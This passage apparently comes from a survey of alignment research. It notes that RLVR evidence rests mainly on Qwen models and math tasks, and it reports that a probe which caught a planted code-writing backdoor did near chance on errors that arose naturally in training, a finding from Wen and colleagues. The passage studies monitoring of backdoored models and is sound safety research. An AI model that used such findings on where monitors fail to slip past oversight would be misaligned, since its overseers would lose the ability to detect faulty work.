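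The evidence from RLVR is narrow as well. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. Automated raters in these studies usually accept or reject single answers, whereas RLHF puts a reward model between the raters and the policy. The reward model can add its own errors or smooth out some of the raters' errors. The results therefore apply to RLHF only by analogy, except where someone has tested them with people.

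Faults that researchers plant may differ from those that training produces, and Wen and colleagues found an example. In earlier work, researchers trained a simple detector on a model's internal activity to recognise when a model with a planted backdoor was writing flawed code. The detector scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on the wrong programs from their own trained model, and it did little better than guessing.
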